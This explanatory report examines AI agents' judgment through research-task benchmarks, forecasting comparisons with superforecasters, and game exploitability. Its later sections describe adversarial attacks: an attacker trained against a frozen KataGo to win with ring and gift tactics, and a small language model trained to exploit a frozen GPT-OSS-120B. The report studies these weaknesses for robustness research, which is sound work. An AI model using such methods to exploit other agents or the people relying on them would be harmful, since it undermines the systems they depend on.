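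Neither test separately measures how well agents handle ambiguity. A research paper can fail because the agent misunderstood the goal, chose bad data or wrote unclearly, and the 65% average on Epoch's tasks also combines several skills. Researchers could give agents the same job once with a complete brief and once with an important detail missing, and have someone available to answer questions. The difference between the two scores would show how much the ambiguity lowered performance.

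### Is the gap closing?

METR's 2026 study allows the most direct comparison, because it has test scores and maintainers' verdicts for the same code from models released over more than a year. Test scores rose about 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so the widening gap could easily be due to chance. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the gap narrowed. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the trend among 2026 models could be different.

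The Remote Labor Index shows that agents are improving quickly at work that people have to judge. It can't show whether they are catching up with their performance on work that a program can score, because it has no matching set of automatically graded projects. The automated judge's growing error doesn't show that the gap is widening, either. The Center for AI Safety set the judge's threshold to match human verdicts on the older models, so its error on those models was bound to be almost zero.

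Figures from everyday use suggest that agents still depend on people, but don't show whether that dependence is changing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its successful agent tasks of 4 to 8 hours still needed human intervention. An intervention could mean correcting a serious mistake or just answering a reasonable question of the kind a good employee would also ask. That month, The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort* quoted the company as saying that people still set its research priorities and judge the results.

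Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The gap would be expected if much of the extra code needed repair or never passed review, but also if the code were fine and companies took just as long as before to decide what to release.

No study has yet compared agents' performance on open-ended research over time. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on a larger set of papers. Until then, the evidence that agents lack research judgment comes mainly from two questions and one repeat. Human researchers had produced work on both questions that they considered fit to submit, so neither question was beyond human ability.

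## Does AI forecasting show good judgment without fast feedback?

Forecasting tests judgment on hundreds of questions, compared with two in the research experiments. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. They have a weaker record at predicting what would happen if someone acted differently, and there is little evidence about their long-range forecasts.

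Someone forecasting in December whether a government will fall by March can't run a test to check the answer. They have to judge which news matters, how often similar governments have fallen, and whether this one is different. The forecast can be verified, but not until March. Forecasting also avoids a common problem with AI tests. As Epoch AI points out, a model can't have seen the answers during training, because they don't exist yet.

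### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. An event that happens counts as 1 and an event that doesn't counts as 0, so lower scores are better. In this made-up example, two people forecast a strike, which happens, and a flood, which doesn't:

| | Strike (happens) | Flood (doesn't happen) | Brier score |
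|---|---|---|---|
| Ana says 80% and 30% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 | 0.065 |
| Ben says 100% and 60% | (1 − 1)² = 0 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | 0.18 |

Ben was more confident about the strike and was right, but his mistake about the flood hurt his score far more than the strike forecast had helped it. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% can expect a worse score of 0.25. Even a forecaster who knows the exact chance can't expect to do better than 0.21. A Brier score therefore means little unless we know how hard the questions were, and researchers have to compare forecasters with each other.

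The usual human standard for AI forecasting is the superforecaster. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Good Judgment owns the trademark on the word (*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, 2025). It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison with AI, but it is also one of the best-informed critics of that comparison.

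### The parity report

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main benchmark for AI forecasting. Each round has 500 questions of two kinds. A program writes the dataset questions, such as whether a share price will be higher on a certain date, from templates and databases. The market questions, such as "Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup?", come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

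Cassi AI built the top system in the July 2026 report of likely parity. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, tested the assumption that the system was exactly as accurate as superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41. If the assumption were true, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

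A test with too few questions can give a high p-value even when one forecaster is better, so a high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good. The Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

In May, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions, where looking up a lot of data helps. In July, Cassi became the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. This was more surprising, because market questions more often concern one-off events with no obvious table of past cases.

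### An old human baseline

The superforecasters' forecasts date from 21 July 2024, when 39 of them answered the questions once. Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast*, objects that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The AI systems have since answered different questions. So ForecastBench needs to adjust for difficulty, and on market questions it subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's:

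0.0830 (superforecasters) − 0.1003 (market) = −0.0173

A negative number means that the forecaster beat the market. Cassi's figure, on its own questions, is −0.0220.

This adjustment would be unfair if the market was easier to beat on the superforecasters' questions. Dominus (2026) checked for this in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum analysis with public code. Forecasters did better relative to the market when the market was uncertain, but correcting for the mix of questions moved the superforecasters' figure by only 0.0006, in their favour, so the different questions matter less than they seem to. However, only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions have resolved, and the correction can't show how the superforecasters would have done in teams.

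The published scores can also mislead. ForecastBench converts them to an index on which higher is better, and the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts had not changed. The index depends on how hard the whole pool of market questions is, and the pool had become harder.

The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects that repeating the 2024 method would start the process over without fixing the underlying problem. It would prefer an open contest in which people and AI systems keep updating their forecasts.

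The forecasting site Metaculus already runs a fairer comparison. Each season, a team of its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their records on the site, answers the same new questions as the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the Pros for six seasons. Zero would mean a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
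| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability. If the Pros gave the true outcome 50%, the bots would score −20 by giving it 41% and −0.26 by giving it 49.9%. The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so it is far too small to show that the Pros were really ahead.

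This comparison answers several of the objections to ForecastBench. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring round, in which the Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. ForecastBench tests hundreds of entries, and a superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on other questions, so a bot that had been lucky in qualifying would gain nothing from that luck in the match against the Pros.

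The sample is still small. The spring match had 99 questions, and its result was compatible with anything from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. In the summer, four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, which the team scores don't show.

When Good Judgment published its objections in July, it could cite Metaculus's statement that the Pros had won every season "by a large margin". The 2026 results have made that argument out of date, and they came sooner than expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could pass the Pros by mid-2027, though specialised bots tend to be ahead of general-purpose models.

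### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions that is open to people and bots. In summer 2026 an AI system won for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Metaculus's forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning. Questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data.

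While the summer Cup was still running, the newsletter Telling the Future called recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Its writer works with Preseen, one of the companies that enter bots, so this caution goes against his own interest. Cup entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. They earn points by staying closest to the right answer for longest, which rewards constantly checking the news. With fifty questions, luck also matters a lot. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, only two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer.

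The Cup adds some evidence that AI systems compete with strong human forecasters in live conditions. But the Pros' match, which ended in a near tie, is better evidence of how the best of each compare.

### How much comes from the market price?

Entrants to ForecastBench see a market price with every market question. On a prediction market, a contract that costs 36 cents and pays a dollar if an event happens implies a chance of about 36%. The price combines the traders' judgments, and an entrant can get a respectable score by copying it.

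ForecastBench's own test models did much better when they were given the market price. On the index, where always answering 50% earns about 50 points, they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have earned about 71, so on average the models' own reasoning made their forecasts less accurate than the price. The specialised systems have more tools than these models, so the result doesn't show how they would do without a price.

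Dominus compared 527 entries with the market and found 442 of them significantly less accurate. With so many tests, a few entries would seem to beat the market by luck. After Dominus corrected for this, none was significantly more accurate than the market.

ForecastBench scores entries against the market price on the day the forecasts were due. This comparison is strict because the price given in the question was ten days older and less accurate, so an entry that copied it exactly would tend to do worse than the market. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying it.

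Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) beat the market before the correction. Dominus thinks it fair to leave these two results uncorrected because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis began. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human standard, but less convincing for Cassi, because the Institute had singled it out for ranking high on the same benchmark, and a high rank is partly luck.

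Good Judgment says nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or repackage market prices. Forecasts by an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, where 1 would be a perfect match. But copying alone can't explain Cassi's score of 76.6, because copying the older price would score about 71 and looking up the newest one about 72. The superforecasters, who scored 75.6, had also seen the price, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". Cassi and the superforecasters both seem to have improved on the price by a similar amount.

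Neither could have added much more. In half of the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered the answer nearly certain.

### The Federal Reserve test

The *Financial Times* compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The newspaper tested the AI on past decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to stop it from using knowledge of later events. According to Good Judgment, the AI was only as accurate as the market. In its reasoning for the April 2026 meeting, the AI wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. The newspaper concluded that the AI lacked the judgment to see where the market was wrong.

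The superforecasters were 30% more accurate on these decisions, on average, than futures markets in 2024–2025, according to an earlier *Financial Times* analysis reported in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, the superforecasters gave a cut a 100% probability, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90% before moving closer to the others.

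That example is weaker evidence than it looks. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, so a forecast of 100% earned a perfect Brier score of 0, but a forecast of 90% earned a nearly perfect 0.01. The Federal Reserve also makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and many of them are widely expected. The test supports only the conclusion that one AI system mostly followed the market on one topic. Cassi's results on ForecastBench suggest that other systems can do more than follow the market.

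### Practising on old questions

AI developers may be able to get feedback on forecasting without waiting for future events. The *Hindustan Times* reports that forecasting startups give a bot a snapshot of past data, have it forecast an event that has since happened, and check the answer at once. They can then change the bot's instructions or information, wipe its memory and run the same question again. A developer with a thousand old questions can test a bot on all of them as often as the budget allows, which wouldn't work with a person who remembers how an election turned out.

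This works only where good records exist, as with scoring the bakery memos against past openings. So AI's success at forecasting may partly be another success for training with a verifier, and it can't show on its own that AI would have good judgment where there are no such records to learn from.

When a model practices on old questions, it may already know what happened or may find an article written afterwards. Live results such as the Pros' match are therefore stronger evidence.

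Some evidence suggests that AI models don't need special practice at forecasting to do it well. According to a later post on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. Unless their developers also train them on old forecasting questions, much of their skill must come from other things they have learned.

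*Telling the Future* suggests a different explanation, that forecasting needs less judgment than people assumed. Human forecasters often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. If this explanation is right, AI systems could match people's accuracy with worse judgment by being more thorough. An accuracy score can't distinguish good judgment from thorough research.

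### Conditional and causal forecasts

Someone making a decision usually needs a different kind of forecast from the ones in these tournaments. A government considering a new tax, for example, wants to know what next year's unemployment rate would be with and without the tax, not just what it will be.

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, as if they did not fully grasp the concept. People at the Institute told Astral Codex Ten that AI was probably still worse at this than top superforecasters, that they expected gradual improvement, and that they were preparing a new test.

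Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the question that matters, because two events can go together without one causing the other. Suppose that the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong this year, and that the election has no effect on whether there is a recession next year:

| | Weak economy | Strong economy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the opposition wins | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a recession, whoever wins | 60% | 10% |

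Most opposition victories happen in a weak economy. If the opposition wins, the chance of a recession is therefore 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. If it loses, the chance is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. Both forecasts are correct, and voting for the opposition doesn't change the risk of a recession, but anyone who read the forecasts as causal would conclude that it adds 30 percentage points.

The remedy is to compare the candidates under the same economic conditions. In a weak economy, the chance of a recession is 60% whoever wins, and in a strong one it is 10%. A real election involves many more factors, and ten factors with two possible values each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. No human team would make that many forecasts for one question, but an AI system could with some extra computation. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.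 The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters.

Checking a causal forecast is harder still, because history can't be rerun. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to avoid this problem. Researchers could, for example, save a game at turn 100 and ask an AI system how much building a harbour would change a player's chance of winning. They could then replay the game from that point many times with the harbour and many times without. If the player won 45% of the games with a harbour and 30% without, the right answer would be an increase of 15 percentage points. Researchers can also use the same saved games for ordinary and conditional questions.

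A game is easier to predict than a country, so high scores in Freeciv wouldn't show that an AI system can forecast the effects of a real tax. The researchers are interested in how much less accurate AI systems are on causal questions than on ordinary ones. The gap might be similar in the real world, but experiments in Freeciv can't test that assumption.

### Long-range forecasts

The Cup's questions resolve within about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge in forecasts that span years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this.

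When the outcome isn't yet known, agreement between forecasters is weak evidence of good judgment. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%, depending on the exact wording. All three may have reasoned well, or they may have made the same mistake by relying on the same past trends.

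Forecasts about AI suggest that shared mistakes are a risk. Astral Codex Ten reports that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Problems that year. One explanation is that good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which works badly when a field is changing fast. Another is that these errors amount to one piece of bad luck, because progress in different areas of AI tends to happen together.

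### What forecasting leaves out

In all of these tournaments, someone else has chosen the question, set the deadline and written the rules for deciding the answer. Good Judgment argues in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that no benchmark tests the earlier work of finding out which questions are worth asking. The research agents had the most trouble with a similar task, deciding which idea deserved more time. A model can therefore forecast accurately and still make poor research choices.

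When forecasters don't bet on their predictions, the predictions also rarely affect the outcome. A bot's forecast of an election in Ethiopia, for example, doesn't change the result. But many business decisions based on a prediction can change what happens. Suppose an agent predicts that a rival bakery will keep charging £3 for a loaf next year. The prediction may be sound as long as the agent's client doesn't act on it. If the client cuts its own price to £2.80 to win the rival's customers, the rival may cut its price too, making the prediction wrong.

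## Why can an agent win on average and still be easy to exploit?

An agent can beat most of its opponents and still lose repeatedly to one who has studied it. Its average score can stay high despite this weakness as long as few opponents look for it. Researchers have found such weaknesses in language models playing a simple guessing game and in a Go program that normally beats the best human players.

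### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors for £1 a round. It uses a mixed strategy, which means it picks actions at random with set probabilities, in this case 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. Its opponents play scissors too often, with 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors.

- The agent wins 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 40% of rounds.
- It loses 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 32% of rounds.

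The agent therefore gains 8p a round on average. Then a new opponent notices how often the agent plays rock and starts playing paper every time. The agent now wins only when it plays scissors (20%) and loses whenever it plays rock (50%), so it loses 30p a round on average.

The best response to a fixed strategy is the strategy that earns the most against it. Against this agent, the best response is to always play paper. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action a third of the time, and no strategy can profit on average against that play.

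Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy, beyond what it would get at equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the formula is

exploitability of s = max over t of u(t, s) − v.

Here s is the agent's strategy, t is any strategy the opponent could use, u(t, s) is the opponent's average payoff, and v is the opponent's average payoff at equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, v is zero, so this agent's exploitability is 30p a round.

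An agent can avoid all risk by playing each action a third of the time, but then it earns nothing from opponents who play too much scissors:

| The agent's strategy | Against the scissors-lovers | Against its best response |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 |
| 50% rock, 30% paper, 20% scissors | +8p | −30p |
| Always rock | +40p | −£1 |

Being exploitable is not always a mistake, then. Always playing rock is the most profitable choice for as long as the opponents don't react.

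### What win rates and ratings leave out

A win rate depends on the opponents in the sample. If one opponent in ten always plays paper and the rest favour scissors, the 50/30/20 agent still earns an average of 0.9 × 8p − 0.1 × 30p ≈ 4p a round. It keeps a winning record until about 21% of its opponents have learned to always play paper.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, have a related problem. They give each player a single number, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other. Suppose one program always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Each beats one of the others and loses to the third, so all three end up with the same rating. The ratings then predict close matches, although the same program wins every game between any two of them.

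For this reason, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) ranks game-playing programs with methods that allow for such circles. It also notes that the standard search methods behind strong Go programs can't minimize exploitability in games with hidden information, such as poker.

In a large game nobody can calculate the best response exactly, so researchers train an opponent to approximate it. They freeze the agent they want to test and let the opponent practise against it. This makes learning much easier for the opponent because the agent's behaviour doesn't change. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this in a three-player version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Trained opponents earned about 1 unit a round against an early version of the agent and about 0.25 against later ones. Results like these are only lower bounds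 on how exploitable an agent is, since a better-trained opponent might earn more.

### Six language models play matching pennies

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether language models play equilibrium strategies in a game called asymmetric matching pennies. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. With a base prize of $10 and the largest bonus for Row, the payoffs are:

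| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

Row does well when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column does well when they don't. At equilibrium, each player's probabilities must make the other player's two actions equally good. Otherwise the other player would do better by always choosing one of them.

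Suppose Row plays Top with probability p. Column earns 10p + 20(1 − p) from Left and 20p + 10(1 − p) from Right, and these are equal when p = 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns 80q + 10(1 − q) from Top and 10q + 20(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/8.

The size of Row's large prize has no effect on how Row should play. If the prize fell from $80 to $40, Row should still choose Top half the time, but Column should choose Left a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. A player who simply goes for the large prize is easy to predict.

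Foster tested three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three open-weight models, which anyone can download (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), on the game. Each model played both roles many times, with a new conversation for each decision. Foster set Row's top prize at two, four or eight times the base prize. The prompt described the payoffs but did not mention equilibrium or tell the model to randomize.

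At the highest prize, all six models favored Top, the option that could win it. They chose it in 95% to 99.7% of replies when they reasoned before answering. People did the same in a 2001 experiment by the economists Goeree and Holt, where 96% of subjects chose Top in a game with the same payoff ratios.

This habit is expensive. An opponent who expects Top plays Right and earns almost $20 a round, compared with $15 at equilibrium. Row gets $10 instead of $18.75. (The game is not zero-sum at this prize, which is why Row loses more than Column gains.)

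To measure the weakness across the whole experiment, Foster built an opponent from the models' answers. For each version of the prompt, Foster used half of a model's replies to pick the opponent's best action and the other half to test it. The table shows the opponent's gain over its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all the prizes. The last column covers a second round, in which the models could ask for random numbers.

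| Model | Opponent's gain | Gain when the model had a randomizer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% |

An agent's choices can look mixed on average and still be predictable. When Nemotron played Column at the highest prize, it chose Left in 46.9% of replies, which looks like a mixed strategy. But across all its replies as Column, it chose whichever action the prompt listed first 95.5% of the time. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so the totals came out nearly even. An opponent who knew the order could predict almost every choice.

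### Why the models didn't mix

Foster read a sample of replies in full, including 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku. In nearly all of those 48, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then settled on one action. In one reply, Gemma noted that at equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

That reasoning makes some sense for a single round, because Top and Bottom earn Row the same amount if Column plays the equilibrium. But the next copy of the model reasons the same way and also picks Top, so anyone who has seen a few replies can predict the next one.

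A second task, with no opponent, tested whether the models could choose randomly when given the probabilities. They were told to choose between two letters, for example one with a 25% chance and the other with a 75% chance. With reasoning on, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter every time, and the other four models almost always did.

Showing the models their previous choices changed the pattern. When told to choose 50–50, five of the six switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin switches half the time. When Gemma was told to choose a letter with a probability of one third, 44 of its 48 ten-choice sequences contained that letter exactly three times. Chance would produce about 12 such sequences. The totals roughly match the instructions, but an opponent watching the sequence could often guess the next choice.

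This part of the problem is easy to fix. Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and they then followed the prescribed probabilities about as closely as chance allows. In matching pennies, though, the models had to decide whether to use the tool. Haiku used it in nearly every decision, and the opponent's gain fell to about zero. Gemma used it in 98% of decisions at the lowest prize but only 7% at the two higher prizes, so it kept playing Top. Foster suggests giving the model both the probabilities and the tool when the right mixture is known in advance.

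The experiment was limited to one-off choices, and no money changed hands. The opponent was a calculation made afterwards, so it didn't have to learn during the game as a real player would. It also used each exact prompt, including the order of the options, which a real opponent might not know. Foster describes the three commercial models as frontier models, but the experiment didn't include larger ones such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus.

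It also gives no evidence that agents are more limited than people. An opponent who always played Right against randomly chosen subjects from Goeree and Holt's experiment would have earned about 31% more than at equilibrium, compared with 30% to 33% more against the six models at the same prize. But practice may help people. Foster cites studies in which professional tennis players and footballers taking penalties came closer to the equilibrium mixture than people in laboratories usually do.

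### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, both players see the whole board, so perfect play doesn't need to be random. A Go program can still be exploited if it misjudges certain positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found such positions in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker by a different method:

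1. They froze a copy of KataGo so that it couldn't learn from the games.
2. The attacker started out playing at random and practised against early, weak versions of KataGo before moving on to stronger ones.
3. When the attacker looked ahead, it asked KataGo's own network how KataGo would reply.
4. Training used only the attacker's moves, so the attacker learned to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.

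The game ends when both players pass, and the first attacker learned to get KataGo to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

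A second attacker, trained against the version with the new rule, gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. KataGo lost less often when it examined more positions, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million positions per move, a search that takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

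The attacker is otherwise a bad Go player, and even amateurs beat it. A rating based on its games with amateurs would predict that it has almost no chance against KataGo. Go players had practiced against KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had ever exploited this weakness.

### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old attacker then lost all 50 of its games against one of the updated networks. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated networks, it won 47% of games using a slightly different version of the ring.

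Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair after it had run for longer, along with two others. They put the defender through nine rounds of attack and repair, so that it practised against a series of new attackers. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was to blame. In each case they then trained a fresh attacker. The table gives the results when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move:

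| Repair | Share of games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| A different kind of network | 78% |

The first two repairs helped. Before them, KataGo lost 82% of games even when it examined a million positions per move. After nine rounds, the defender usually beat every earlier attacker. But the last attacker won 42% of games after training with about a quarter of the defender's computation. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

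Nearly all of these attacks were versions of the ring. The differences between versions hardly matter to a person, but what the defender learned about one didn't carry over well to the next. One attack on KataGo's December 2023 network was of a different kind. KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from taking a stone back. This "gift attack" won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Extra look-ahead helped KataGo against the newer attacks too. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, another attacker's win rate against the same network fell from 65% at 4,096 positions per move to 27% at 65,536.

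Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of the repaired programs is as robust as a person, because people can easily learn to avoid the ring. This is evidence that the programs are worse than people at avoiding these particular blunders. It doesn't show that people have fewer weaknesses overall, since nobody can practise for thousands of days against a professional player whose play never changes.

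The problem should also have been easy to fix in Go, because KataGo plays far better than people on average, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the rules determine who won. So a missing verifier can't explain the failure. KataGo's training lacked an opponent who would play so strangely.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used the same approach against language models. The researchers trained a small model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion. The two models could cooperate or take advantage of each other. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger one, and its lead kept growing. The researchers saw a similar pattern against GPT-5 nano. Both targets were running with low reasoning effort,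 so the result may not hold at higher effort. The small model could not exploit an agent trained to handle such opponents.

### When exploitability matters

A weakness does no harm until an opponent finds it and gets a chance to use it. That requires some kind of access to the agent, enough attempts to learn from, and an agent that doesn't change in the meantime.

The ring attacker had unusually good access, because it could query KataGo's network for its reply to any position. When Wang and colleagues tested it against two other Go programs without retraining it, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. But someone who understands a weakness may not need such access. One of the paper's co-authors, an expert Go player, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he also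 beat one of the two other programs. An attacker could likewise practise on a model that anyone can download and then try the same attack on a private one.

The number of attempts an opponent needs varies widely. The ring attack took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor. In Foster's experiment, the opponent needed only five replies to a prompt to choose its action against a commercial model. This difference matters outside games. A rival lobbyist who meets an agent on one bill every two years will never get thousands of days of practice, but might well notice a habit that shows up in five replies.

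An attacker also needs the target to stay the same. Training KataGo against known attacks protected it well against them, and attackers succeeded again only by training against the updated program. An agent whose behaviour changes often is harder to study, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed between releases, so its patterns of behaviour can last for months. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an opponent is still learning, which would be closer to how people adapt after falling for the same trick twice.

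When many copies of one model are in use, an opponent gains more by learning its habits. At the highest prize in Foster's game, two copies playing Row with the same prompt and no randomizer chose the same action 90% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% at equilibrium. Suppose a flour wholesaler learns that one bakery's purchasing agent always accepts the third offer. If a thousand bakeries use the same model with similar instructions, the wholesaler could use that knowledge against all of them, whereas learning a human buyer's habits would help only against that buyer.

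Copies can also share repairs. Once a developer knows about the third-offer habit, a single update could remove it from every bakery's agent, whereas a thousand human buyers would each have to learn to avoid it. The update helps less if it removes only the version of the weakness that the developer has seen.

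## How well do language agents play games against adapting opponents?

General language models have improved quickly at games, but they still lose to specialised programs at poker. For many other games, the recent results come only from matches between language models. These matches rank the models against each other but don't measure how well they play, since the top-ranked model may still be weak. Matches against specialised programs or people are a better measure of a model's absolute level.

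### Language models against each other

In December 2026, Freedom Bunker's *FINISH HIM* described a YouTube contest in which Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6.2 Astra six games to none at the fighting game *Mortal Kombat II*. The month before, agents running another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had beaten Opus 5.5 agents six rounds to three at a team game in *Minecraft*. Neither contest was a careful experiment. In the fighting game, both models ran at low effort and Claude spent about twice as long preparing, so it may have won because it knew the controls better rather than because it anticipated its opponent's moves.

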